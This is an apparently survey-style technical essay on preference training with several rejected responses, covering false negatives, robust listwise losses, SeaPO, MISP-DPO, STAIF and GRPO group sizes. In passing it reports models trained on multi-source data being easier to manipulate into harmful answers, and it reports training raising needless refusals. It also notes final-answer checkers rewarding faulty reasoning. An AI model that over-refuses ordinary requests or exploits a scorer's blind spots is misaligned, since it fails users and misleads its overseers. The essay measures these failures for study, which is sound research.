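The more rejected responses a set has, the more likely it is to include a false negative. If each one has a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false negative is $1-0.9^N$.

| Rejected responses (N) | Chance of at least one false negative | Expected number |
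|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.3 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.7 |
| 15 | 79% | 1.5 |

Independence is a simplification, because most samples may be acceptable for an easy prompt and nearly all may be wrong for a hard one. If the responses to a prompt were always either all acceptable or all unacceptable, the chance that a set contains a false negative would stay at 10 per cent for every N, but every response in an affected set would be a false negative.

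On average, a tenth of the rejected responses are mislabelled, whatever the value of N. The loss determines how much harm they do. Suppose a set has seven rejected responses, one of which is acceptable and so a false negative. After some training, the preferred response and the false negative both have an implicit reward of 2, and the six correctly rejected responses have a reward of −2. The softmax loss then puts 90 per cent of its downward push on the false negative. A sum of separate DPO pairs puts 82 per cent on it, and an averaging loss such as DMPO puts 14 per cent.

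The selection rule also affects the risk of rejecting good responses. Taking the lowest-scoring responses is relatively safe if the reward model is reliable. The cluster rule is riskier because it may have to reject the worst member of a cluster of good responses. In recommendation, Zhu and colleagues resample the rejected items to favour those with high weights under the current model, but this could also favour items the user would have liked.

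A developer can lower the risk by rejecting only responses that score well below the preferred one. A cluster without such a response would then add nothing to the set. AMPO's general description has a similar safeguard, since it treats every selected response with an above-average score as preferred. But the algorithm in the paper uses a single preferred response and treats all the others as rejected.

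### Training against a wrong ranking

Another remedy is to change the loss so that it relies less on the labels. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) does this for the full-ranking Plackett-Luce loss. Earlier robust versions of DPO mostly guard against unrepresentative prompts or pairs, while this method takes the prompt and the list of responses as given and allows for errors only in their order.

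They suppose that the recorded ranking may be wrong with a probability of up to ρ, and train against the most damaging possibility. The loss is an average over possible rankings, so the worst case puts all of ρ on the single ranking with the highest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{recorded ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\sigma}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

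where σ runs over all K! orders of the responses. Eight responses have 40,320 orders, but there is no need to try them all. Wu and colleagues prove that the highest loss always comes from sorting the responses by implicit reward, lowest first. The order affects the Plackett-Luce loss only through the logarithms of the weight that remains before each choice, and this weight stays high for longest when the responses with the least weight leave first.

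For the earlier list of four mould answers, the worst-case ranking is the reverse of the model's own order and has a loss of 5.40. The recorded ranking has a loss of 4.78, so the robust loss at ρ = 0.1 is 0.9 × 4.78 + 0.1 × 5.40 = 4.84.

The effect is easiest to see with two responses. Once the preferred response is ahead, the worst case is that the label is the wrong way round, and the loss becomes

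$$-(1-\rho)\log\sigma(d)-\rho\log\sigma(-d)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the implicit rewards. It is lowest when $\sigma(d)=1-\rho$. At ρ = 0.1, training therefore stops widening the margin at 2.2, whereas ordinary DPO would widen it indefinitely. A false negative does less damage because the loss no longer rewards driving it ever further down.

The same limit stops training from pushing real mistakes down further. Suppose the model has learned the right order for the mould answers, with implicit rewards of 2 for the good answer, 1 for the invented trial, 0 for the refusal and −3 for the vinegar advice. The worst-case ranking puts the vinegar advice first. With ρ = 0.1, the recorded ranking pushes the likelihood of that advice down with a strength of 0.06 and the worst-case ranking pushes it up with a strength of 0.10, so training starts to make the advice more likely again.

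The worst case is also an implausible error. Wu and colleagues list near-ties and disagreement between annotators among the sources of noise, and these are most likely to swap neighbouring responses. Few judges would rank the vinegar advice above the good answer. Allowing only swaps between responses with similar scores would fit these sources of noise better, but sorting might no longer find the worst case.

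Wu and colleagues prove convergence for a simplified model whose scores are a linear function of fixed features. For a fixed dataset, the robust loss is then convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Their bound on the number of training steps needed to come within ε of the lowest loss grows in proportion to 1/ε² and roughly with the square of the list's length. When the model generates new lists during training, they prove only that it approaches a stationary point, which need not be the best solution. A neural network's features change as it learns, so neither result applies directly to a language model.

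Wu and colleagues report that when they trained language models on fixed datasets, the robust loss largely preserved performance with clean labels and helped with corrupted rankings, especially when severe noise affected the top position. They also trained models on their own samples, ranked by a reward model, and found that the correction made larger lists more reliable and improved the scores from both the reward model and a GPT-4 judge. This robustness has little effect on the reward model's consistent errors. If the reward model always ranks longer answers higher, the recorded rankings will favour length on every prompt, and a small ρ will limit how strongly the language model learns that preference but won't reverse it.

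## Does covering more failure types prevent more kinds of failure?

To find out whether varied rejected responses prevent varied failures, a developer has to measure the rate of each type of failure separately. Suppose a judge checks a model's answers to a large set of new prompts for four faults. The invented figures below show the percentage of answers with each fault before training and after training with each of two methods.

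| Failure type | Before training | After method A | After method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 20 | 8 | 15 |
| Faulty logic | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Unsafe help | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Needless refusal | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 10 | 7 | 7.75 |

Method A has the lower average because it removes so many fabrications, but it leaves unsafe help unchanged and makes needless refusals more common. Method B lowers all four rates, so it has better coverage. One way to express this is the relative fall in the rate $f_t$ of each failure type $t$:

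$$c_t=1-\frac{f_t^{\text{after}}}{f_t^{\text{before}}}$$

The failure type that improved least has the lowest value. This value is −0.50 for method A, whose refusal rate rose by half, and 0.17 for method B.

This is hard to measure when faults are rare. With 500 prompts, a rate of 4 per cent means 20 bad answers, and a fall to 15 could easily be chance. It takes about 2,600 prompts per model for a fall from 4 to 3 per cent to reach the usual threshold for significance. The lowest of several values is the most likely to be low by chance, so it should be checked on a second set of prompts.

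A good test also leaves some failure types out of the training data. If a model trained against fabrication, faulty logic and unsafe help also makes fewer needless refusals, it has learned something more general than how to avoid those three faults. It may instead refuse more often, which would mean that training reduced some faults but made another worse.

Finally, the test has to check ordinary ability, because a model can make fewer mistakes just by answering less. A model that starts refusing half of all prompts will produce about half as many fabrications, even if the share of its answers that contain one hasn't changed.

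The most closely related experiments test only parts of the hypothesis, and some of their results count against it. None of them separates the effects of the number of rejected responses, the variety of their faults and the loss while also measuring how often each fault occurs.

### Three types of injected error

Rao and colleagues compare fault types most directly. In their method, SeaPO, the model to be trained rewrites good UltraFeedback answers to include a named type of error. A correctness error is a wrong fact or calculation, a logic error is a contradiction or an unsupported conclusion, and a hallucination is made-up content. In one hallucination example, an answer about atomic theory in Descartes' time is changed to describe a theory of tiny invisible fairies. As a control, the model also inserts errors of no particular type.

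They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each kind of rewrite and on several mixtures. The table shows two averages and two of the seven test scores, those for GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common falsehoods, and its MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the true option the highest probability.

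| Errors in the rejected responses | GSM8K | TruthfulQA MC1 | Average of all seven scores | Average without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| Untargeted | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 | 71.3 |
| Logic | 71.8 | 59.5 | 69.1 | 70.6 |
| Correctness | 69.6 | 57.8 | 68.3 | 70.4 |
| Hallucination | 74.4 | 60.8 | 69.9 | 71.3 |
| Logic and correctness | 79.8 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
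| Logic and hallucination | 77.5 | 62.8 | 70.7 | 71.9 |
| Correctness and hallucination | 75.7 | 61.8 | 70.2 | 71.6 |
| All three, in different responses | 75.4 | 60.2 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| All three, in each response | 79.5 | 50.2 | 69.1 | 73.7 |

Mixing failure types raised the overall average only slightly above that of the best single type. Training on hallucination errors alone scored 69.9, compared with 70.2 for the mixture of all three types and 70.7 for the best mixture. But a developer wouldn't know in advance which single type was best, and the three types averaged 69.1 when used alone, so mixing them is a reasonable precaution.

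Without TruthfulQA, which supplies two of the seven scores, the average more clearly favours covering more failure types, and every mixture of types beats every type used alone. The lead comes from GSM8K and from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The model whose rejected responses each contained all three kinds of error has the highest average, but it also has the lowest score on MC1, a TruthfulQA measure, of any model that received preference training. The average doesn't show this trade-off, with or without TruthfulQA.

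The model trained half on logic errors and half on correctness errors unexpectedly fell outside the range of the two single-type models on all seven scores. Its MC1 score of 52.6 is below both, and below the result for untargeted errors, while its GSM8K score of 79.8 is far above both. The two types of error may interact, but scores may also vary a good deal between training runs. Rao and colleagues report only one random seed and no measure of that variation, so a difference of a point or less between mixtures means little.

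They conclude that training against an error type improves performance on tasks where that error is common, but the results for single error types are less clear-cut. Training against logic or correctness errors, the two types they associate with mathematics, slightly lowered the GSM8K score, while training against hallucination errors raised it. Untargeted errors gave the best score on MATH, a harder set of problems. All three types raised MC1 by 15 to 18 points. An error type's effect on a test therefore doesn't depend much on whether the two match, which weakens the case for including an example of every type.

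The types also overlap, since Rao and colleagues include reasoning errors in their definition of correctness, and an invented fact is also a factual error. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, found the intended error in about 44,000 to 47,000 of the rewrites of each type. With roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, that would leave a quarter to a third of the rewrites without it. The check didn't measure how many "logic" rewrites also contained invented facts.

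### What SeaPO leaves open

Each prompt in these experiments probably had only one rejected response. Rao and colleagues don't state the number, but they describe the mixtures as shares of the data, such as 50 per cent logic and 50 per cent hallucination. If so, the failure types varied only across prompts, and the results don't show whether several faults on the same prompt work better.

The main experiments also use KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a loss that takes single responses labelled acceptable or unacceptable and raises or lowers each one's implicit reward relative to a common reference point. The argument that a varied set forces a model to favour the good answer over every faulty one at once doesn't apply to KTO, because KTO never directly compares two responses to the same prompt. In the mould example, it would lower the implicit reward of the vinegar advice without comparing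 that advice directly with the good answer.

In a smaller comparison, changing the rejected responses raised the average by about 4.5 points, while changing the loss from DPO to KTO raised it by less than one. Training on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs gave an average of 64.8 with DPO and 65.7 with KTO. Training on the three-type rewrites gave 69.4 with DPO and 70.2 with KTO.

Most of that improvement came from using rejected answers that are more reliably wrong, rather than from covering more faults. The original responses were sampled, and some may be as good as the preferred one. With KTO, the average rose from 65.7 with those responses to 68.5 with untargeted rewrites, then to 69.9 with hallucination errors alone and 70.2 with all three error types.

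None of the seven scores is a failure rate. In TruthfulQA, the model chooses among written options, so the score doesn't measure how often the model makes things up in its own answers. HumanEval, the coding test, counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of failing each attempt would still solve 99 per cent of the problems.

The results for other models show that an average can be badly misleading. After training on the three-type mixture, Llama3-8B's average rose from 57.3 to 60.9. Its TruthfulQA MC1 score rose by 18.8 points, but it lost 2.2 points on MATH, 2.9 on GSM8K and 5.6 on BBH. Without TruthfulQA, its average fell by 1.5 points. Qwen2.5-14B showed almost the reverse pattern, improving by four to five points in mathematics and reasoning but barely changing on TruthfulQA. The same mixture of faults can therefore improve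 different abilities in different models, and it can weaken some models' ordinary abilities.

### Severity matters as much as type

Rao and colleagues also varied how badly the rewrites went wrong, without specifying the type of error.

| Severity of the errors | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA MC1 | Average of all seven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 | 64.3 |
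| Minor | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 | 66.4 |
| Moderate | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 | 67.4 |
| Major | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| Critical | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 | 64.4 |

Rejected responses with many errors worked best, and those that were almost entirely wrong (the critical rewrites) gave practically no gain. Xiao and colleagues also found that the lowest-scored sample in a large pool makes a poor rejected response. Judges who ignored factual errors scored the critical rewrites far below the others, at 3.5 out of 10 compared with 6.5 for rewrites with major errors, so the model could probably recognise the critical rewrites without learning anything about facts or reasoning.

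The average differs by 4.1 points between the best and worst severity, but by only 1.6 between the best and worst single type of error. An experiment that compares error types therefore has to match them for severity, or it may attribute an effect of severity to variety. It also has to match the skill of the model that writes the errors. The trained model averaged 66.4 when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote them, 70.2 when it wrote its own, and 71.0 when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote them.

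Training with minor-error responses as the rejected examples gave the highest MATH score but lowered the GSM8K score by eight points. A response with one small error is nearly identical to the good answer, so likelihood displacement may have caused the drop, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

### Wrong images in place of wrong answers

Unlike SeaPO, Li and colleagues' method, MISP-DPO, combines a varied set of rejected examples with a joint loss. It compares one correct image with three wrong ones and adds an ordinary DPO loss on a pair of text responses.

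They choose the wrong images using CLIP, a model that gives images and texts comparable embeddings. For each candidate, they combine the embeddings of the image and the prompt into one vector and subtract it from the correct image's vector. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, then breaks down these differences. Ideally, one component would represent a change of object, another a change of colour or layout.

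A candidate gets a high score $s_i$ if its difference from the correct image is hard to rebuild or activates the components strongly. The selection then picks one image at a time, each time choosing the candidate with the highest value of

$$s_i+\kappa\,\min_{j\in S}\big(1-\cos(z_i,z_j)\big)$$

where $z_i$ holds the component activations of candidate $i$, $S$ is the set of images already chosen and $\kappa$ sets the weight on variety. The second term favours an image that is wrong in a different way from the others. For a picture of a fruit cake, the selected images include other kinds of cake, unrelated food and a scene in which a cake is present but not the main subject.

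The best control is a version of the method that uses three random images, which keeps the number of images and the loss the same. The table shows the percentage of MMHal-Bench answers that contain a hallucination.

| Model | Before training | DPO on text alone | Three random images | Three selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.1 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 11.5 |
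| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.3 | 18.8 | 16.7 | 13.5 |

This is a real failure rate, and the selected images did better than random ones for every model. But the percentages after training are consistent with a 96-question test, so the differences are four, five and three answers. For the larger Qwen model, DPO on text alone did as well as the selected images. The benchmark has eight question types, and results for each would have partly measured coverage, but the comparison gives only the total.

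Selection also changed other things besides variety. The scoring rule favours images that differ strongly from the correct one, as measured by the autoencoder, so the selected images may be better rejected examples even without the term that rewards differences among them. Comparing the full rule with the same rule at $\kappa=0$ would separate this effect from that of variety.

### What the reviewers asked for

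ICLR 2026 accepted the paper, and reviewers raised several of the same problems in their public reviews. One reviewer asked for ablations that isolate each part of the method, with a measure of uncertainty across random seeds. Li and colleagues replied with a table for the smaller Qwen model but did not include the uncertainty measure.

| Version | HallusionBench, all answers | POPE | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|
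| Full method | 65.5 | 87.8 | 74.3 |
| Average loss in place of the softmax | 64.3 | 87.4 | 72.3 |
| Random images in place of selected ones | 65.0 | 87.5 | 72.0 |

HallusionBench and POPE test for hallucination, and MMVP tests fine visual distinctions. Changing either the loss or the images lowered the scores, so this experiment comes closest to separating the effect of the loss from that of variety. The effects on the first two tests are about one point or less. The larger difference on MMVP is doubtful because the paper's main table shows random images scoring higher than the full method (74.25 versus 72.0), the reverse of the figures in the reply.

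Another reviewer proposed giving every method a single wrong image, to separate the benefit of careful selection from that of using several images. Li and colleagues declined, saying that their method is designed for three and that a single image would change how training works. They did vary the number of images for their own method, and found that performance peaked at three and that five lowered the HallusionBench result. They told the reviewer that after two or three strong differences, further candidates tend to repeat them. The reviewer had already objected that the selection rule is supposed to prevent such redundancy.

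Their explanation is consistent with the softmax loss, which divides a limited push among all the rejected responses in a set, including near-duplicates. If it is right, adding more responses to a set would soon stop adding variety, at least with ordinary photographs.

The reviews also prompted a proof that the method's gradient estimate is unbiased. The proof assumes that the wrong images are drawn at random from a known distribution, and corrects for each image's chance of being drawn. But the selection rule always takes the candidate with the highest value, so the proof doesn't describe how the method actually selects images.

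The results were more reassuring on general ability, which the third reviewer had asked about. All three models scored slightly higher after training on SEED-Bench, a broad test of image understanding. Using selected rather than random images added only 0.02 to 0.35 points, so any benefit from selection seems to concern hallucination more than general ability.

### Three ways to miss an instruction

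For text, *STAIF* shows the clearest gain from using several rejected responses. Its prompts contain up to 29 constraints, such as a tone, an audience, a word limit or a file format. The first training stage applies the one-versus-many softmax loss to soft constraints, which need judgement, and the second applies reinforcement learning to hard constraints, which a program can check.

To make rejected responses, the method alters the instruction in three ways and has a language model answer each altered version. The first version drops half of the soft constraints, the second drops all of them, and the third reverses them, for example by asking for a casual tone instead of a formal one. The method then marks all three answers as rejected for the original instruction.

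The table compares training on one rejected response per prompt with training on three, after the first stage. It gives the percentage of prompts for which the response met every requirement. IFEval and IFBench check the requirements with a program, and CFBench uses GPT-4.1 as a judge.

| Model | Rejected responses | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One | 76.3 | 34.0 | 43 |
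| Qwen2.5-7B | Three | 79.4 | 38.4 | 46 |
| Tulu3-8B | One | 76.5 | 31.6 | 30 |
| Tulu3-8B | Three | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |

The three-response version also scored higher on every other measure reported, both after the first stage and after the whole training. The direction is consistent, but the wins aren't independent, because the scores overlap heavily and each model was trained once. Of the two program-checked tests, IFBench is better evidence than IFEval because the training used IFEval to choose the best checkpoint.

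*STAIF* doesn't state which of the three rejected responses the single-response version used. If it used the one that ignored half of the soft constraints, the three-response version added more severe failures. If it used the one with the constraints reversed, the three-response version added milder ones. The comparison therefore changes the number, variety and severity of the rejected responses together.

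The set of rejected responses also covers only two types of failure, omission and contradiction, because dropping half of the constraints and dropping all of them differ only in degree. A fairer test of variety would compare this set with three responses that all omit constraints.

Ordinary DPO on the same dataset is a useful second baseline. With Qwen, it scored 78.1 on IFEval and 35.2 on IFBench, higher than the version with one rejected response on both. DPO that covered soft and hard constraints together scored 79.1 and 36.9. Training on three rejected responses improved on those scores by only 0.3 points on IFEval and 1.5 on IFBench.

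Learning to respect one kind of requirement may carry over to another. The first stage alters only soft constraints, yet Qwen's score on IFEval, which checks hard constraints, as IFBench does, rose from 69.4 before training to 79.4. The developers checked every preferred response against its hard constraints and discarded those that failed, but they describe no such check for the rejected ones. Some rejected responses probably broke hard constraints too, which could be a simpler explanation for the gain, since training would then have covered that fault.

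*STAIF* breaks down its results by type of constraint and finds gains on most types. This comes close to measuring coverage, but the paper compares the untrained model with the two stages of training rather than comparing training on one rejected response with training on three.

The paper also offers a theoretical reason for using more rejected responses. Its loss has the same form as InfoNCE, which gives a lower bound on the mutual information between prompts and good responses, meaning how much one reveals about the other. With K responses, that bound is

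$$I(x;y)\;\ge\;\log K-\mathcal{L}$$

so it can never exceed 0.69 for a pair or 1.39 for four responses. A larger K allows a higher bound. But the inequality holds when the other responses are random draws unrelated to the prompt, whereas these are deliberate near-misses. It also treats all random draws alike and contains nothing about the variety of their faults.

### When the fault depends on the prompt

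Each rejected response in the *STAIF* data answers an altered instruction, so it could be the preferred response to that instruction, as in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*. For example, a casual answer that is wrong only because the user asked for a formal one could be preferred if the instruction asked for a casual one.

Using both directions could keep a model from learning to favour one style regardless of the prompt. If the formal answer is always preferred, the model can lower its loss by becoming more formal everywhere. If the same two answers also appear with the preference reversed, under a prompt that asks for a casual tone, that shift helps with one comparison and hurts with the other. To do well on both, the model has to use the prompt. Rejecting both a needless refusal and unsafe advice on the mould question has a similar purpose, but there the opposing pressure comes from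 a second rejected response instead of a second prompt.

Reversing a pair works only for faults that depend on the request. Hardly any prompt makes a chlorine-producing cleaning mixture the right advice, and an invented medical trial is acceptable only in fiction. Such faults have no reversed pair, so the developer needs a rejected response that shows the fault.

### Errors from a checklist

Failure types are easier to define precisely for tool calls than for ordinary conversation. In *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) list eight common errors in tool calls, including a wrong tool name, a missing or redundant parameter, a value of the wrong type and an invalid output format. A second checklist for each tool adds errors specific to that tool. They then prompt a model to introduce listed errors into correct calls.

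Cui and colleagues (not the Cui of UltraFeedback) made one incorrect tool call for each query and trained with KTO on 12,000 labelled examples. As with SeaPO, the error types vary across prompts. They report two F1 scores, one for tool names alone and one for names together with parameters. F1 combines missed items with wrongly added ones, so it can't show whether one error became more common as another declined. A program could easily count each of the eight error types separately, which would make this setup well suited to measuring coverage.

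They chose KTO because DPO worked badly on their data. A correct call and its altered version may differ by only a few tokens, and in their DPO run the gradient shrank towards zero while the probability of the correct calls fell along with that of the incorrect ones. This problem, called likelihood displacement, is a risk with injected errors in general. Editing a correct response isolates one type of failure because the rest of the response stays the same, but the two responses are then nearly identical, and such pairs are prone to displacement. Eight edits of the same call would have varied faults but would still be near-copies.

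Cui and colleagues also argue mathematically that KTO avoids the problem. Their argument requires the preferred response to have a larger weight in the gradient than the rejected one. At the first training step the two weights are equal unless the developer sets them differently, so KTO alone doesn't guarantee that condition. In the SeaPO experiments, DPO on edited answers did nearly as well as KTO, which suggests that the problem depends on how much of the response the edit changes.

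### More sources, weaker safety

Using responses from several models is different from covering several failure types, and it can make the trained model less safe. *More is Less* (2025), a paper on safety training with DPO, found that preference data from several models improved results on general tasks but made the trained model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. Training on data generated only by the model itself produced a safer model. The paper's explanation is that responses from different models are easy to tell apart, so the model can meet the training objective by learning superficial differences.

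Suppose a certain style of opening appears in 90 per cent of the preferred responses and 10 per cent of the rejected ones, while a proper refusal of a harmful request appears in 95 per cent and 60 per cent respectively. The opening is nine times as common in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones, and the refusal only 1.6 times, so the style is a much stronger signal. Adding more rejected responses from more models won't remove that signal as long as the preferred responses keep their own recognisable style. Edited answers largely avoid this problem, but Rao and colleagues noticed that hallucination errors often went with shorter outputs, and length is also a superficial difference.

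This result is a reason not to substitute general benchmarks for a safety test. The data from several models would have counted as an improvement by most of the measures in these experiments. A safety test also needs separate rates for harmful help and needless refusal, since a model can improve either one by making the other worse. The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues didn't vary the types of fault within a set, and Rao and colleagues list safety among the error types they left out. So none of these experiments directly tests the conflict between unsafe advice and excessive caution, where a varied set should have its clearest advantage over a single pair.

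## What does it cost, and how does it compare with reinforcement learning on groups of samples?

How much computation and time extra rejected responses require depends mostly on whether they already exist. A convenient unit of computation is the forward pass, in which a model processes a response once and computes its probability. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes about twice as much arithmetic. Generating a response takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over it, but more time, because the model produces the tokens one after another.

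The table counts these units for one prompt. It assumes responses of equal length and a reward model as large as the model being trained, and it excludes the prompt itself.

| Cost per prompt, in forward passes | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the responses | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Scoring them | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Reference model's probabilities | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Training, forward pass | 2 | 4 | 8 |
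| Training, backward pass | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Total if responses and scores already exist | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Using seven rejected responses therefore takes four times as much compute as using one. It takes only twice as much if the developer would otherwise sample and score all eight responses but train on just the best and the worst. In that case, generation and scoring take 16 units and training on the pair takes 8, for a total of 24, compared with 48 when training on all eight.

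Calculating the loss itself takes almost no time. Yamashita and colleagues use a loss that adds up the probabilities of many possible rankings of eight responses, and calculating it added less than 0.1 per cent to the training time in their coding experiments.

### What a developer can store or share

The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probability for each response in a fixed dataset once and store it. This saves no arithmetic in one pass over the data, but it frees the memory that the reference model would occupy during training, and later runs can reuse the stored values. Responses sampled during training need a new calculation each time.

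Splitting a set of responses into separate pairs wastes computation. One preferred and seven rejected responses make seven pairs, so the model processes 14 responses because the preferred one is repeated in each pair. With a joint loss, the model processes only eight. The same is true when summing pair losses, if the software keeps the set together.

All the responses also share a prompt. If the prompt is a 1,000-token document and each of eight answers has 300 tokens, processing them separately takes 10,400 tokens, while processing the document only once takes 3,400. Generation software commonly avoids the repetition by storing the model's intermediate results for the prompt. In training, the developer has to put the answers in one sequence after the prompt and block attention between them.

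Training on more rejected responses need not take much more memory. A common setup with the Adam optimiser needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter model, however many responses there are. The intermediate results stored for the backward pass normally grow with N, but they don't all have to be held at once. Each response's weight in the gradient of the softmax loss depends on the other responses, so a developer can compute all the weights in a first pass that stores nothing else, then process the responses one at a time and multiply each gradient by its weight. This gives the same result if the network has no random components, and takes about a third more arithmetic.

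Library support is a more practical limit. In the 2025 releases of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this stage of training, the DPO trainer took one preferred and one rejected response per example. It offered a two-response version of NCA but no one-versus-many or full-ranking loss, so developers who wanted one had to write it themselves. TRL and verl, another open-source library, had much better support for reinforcement learning on groups of samples.

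### Group-relative policy optimisation

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in 2024 as a cheaper alternative to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how well the model will do on a prompt, and rewards responses that do better than predicted. GRPO replaces the critic with a group of G responses that the model has just generated for the same prompt. An automatic checker or a reward model scores each one, and the training step uses

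$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$, called the advantage, more likely and those with a negative one less likely. GRPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model, and it can add a penalty for leaving the reference model.

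If a checker marks one of four samples as correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. At its first step, the one-versus-many softmax loss gives each of the four responses a share of 0.25.

| | Correct response | Each incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| One-versus-many softmax, first step, leaving out β | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Score minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

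The first two rows are identical, and GRPO multiplies both numbers by 2.3. The first two rows match for any number of rejected responses, as long as exactly one response is correct. If several are correct, subtracting the mean gives the same first step as Mult-DPO, a loss that trains the model to rank every preferred response above every rejected one.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the size of the whole update. With k correct responses among G, it is

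$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar g_{+}-\bar g_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar g_{+}$ and $\bar g_{-}$ are the average log-probability gradients of the correct and incorrect responses. The fraction is the standard deviation of the scores. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, has the square of that fraction instead. Dividing therefore gives relatively more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

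The difference between the averages for correct and incorrect responses equals the average difference over all correct-incorrect pairs. For this reason, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) describes GRPO as an implicit contrast between every such pair, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that GRPO and DPO push along the same pairwise directions with different positive weights. The difference in weights matters because DPO reduces a pair's weight as the margin between the two responses grows, while GRPO's advantage depends only on the scores.

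A response's length can also affect how much each of its tokens is weighted. The original GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a 100-token one. According to *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025), the standard loss in TRL's GRPO trainer instead averages over all the tokens in the group, which removes this difference.

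de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026), in *Follow the Winners*, derive both methods from a model of choices within a batch. DPO is the Plackett-Luce case with two samples. For GRPO, they start from a choice of one winner and get a coefficient equal to the log of each response's softmax share, computed from its score. GRPO's score minus the group mean is an upper bound on this coefficient. They acknowledge that maximising an upper bound doesn't guarantee a better value of the original objective. With one correct sample in four, the exact coefficients are −0.74 for the correct response and −1.74 for the others, so all four would get a downward push. GRPO adds the same amount to each, which makes the correct one positive.

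### Fresh samples and fixed sets

The similarity ends after the first step because GRPO draws new responses as the model changes. If the model gives the vinegar advice in 30 per cent of its answers about mould and refuses in 5 per cent, a group will on average contain six times as many answers with the vinegar advice as refusals. GRPO therefore trains most strongly against the faults that the model currently produces most often. The softmax loss on a fixed set doesn't do this, because its implicit rewards measure change from the reference model. Training on a fixed set may also keep penalising a fault that the model no longer has.

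Fresh samples seldom include rare faults. If the model recommends the chlorine-producing mixture once in 1,000 answers, a group of eight has a 0.8 per cent chance of containing that advice. A developer using a fixed set of rejected responses can include it for every relevant prompt. This matters most for rare but serious faults, because training on fresh samples can discourage a fault only after the model has produced it.

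GRPO also depends on what the scorer can detect. A checker that reads only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives a full score to a solution that reaches the correct result through faulty logic, and training then reinforces that logic. If the only possible scores are right and wrong, all faults count the same.

### How large does a group need to be?

A group in which every response gets the same score has no effect, because all its advantages are zero. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses in a group get the same score is $p^G+(1-p)^G$.

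| Chance of solving the problem | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 82% | 43% | 19% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 66% | 44% |

Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that the model would learn nothing from 44 per cent of groups of eight samples. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) notes that a fixed group of eight can be too small for a hard question and larger than necessary for an easy one.

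Yet very small groups can work well. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report that models trained with groups of two kept 98.1 per cent of the performance of groups of 16, with 12.5 per cent of the samples and 21 per cent of the training time. A group of two contributes to training only when one response is right and the other wrong, so this is close to DPO on a fresh pair. Comparing groups of two with groups of 16 is the nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning to comparing one rejected response with many, and the result suggests that the number of responses per prompt matters little for mathematics and similar tasks.

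They argue that GRPO works by contrasting good and bad responses, and that group size affects only how noisy the estimate of that contrast is. But Bay and Yearick show that when GRPO normalizes by the standard deviation, group size also changes the expected update. By their formula, a problem with a 5 per cent success rate needs 69 samples to get 95 per cent of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a problem with a 50 per cent success rate needs 11.

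These two findings can be reconciled. For a group of two, the formula gives the same expected update as plain training on the success rate, with no extra weight for hard problems. Wu, Ma and colleagues also derive this difference in weighting. Training with small groups therefore optimizes a slightly different objective, and a developer who cares mainly about average accuracy may lose little by using small groups. The loss should be larger on problems the model seldom solves, and an average over easier benchmarks could hide it.

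Results for a different method suggest a middle group size. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) tried group sizes from 1 to 16 on four web search tests and found that accuracy levelled off at around eight. Every run had the same number of training steps, so the larger groups also used more samples.

### Learning from failures alone

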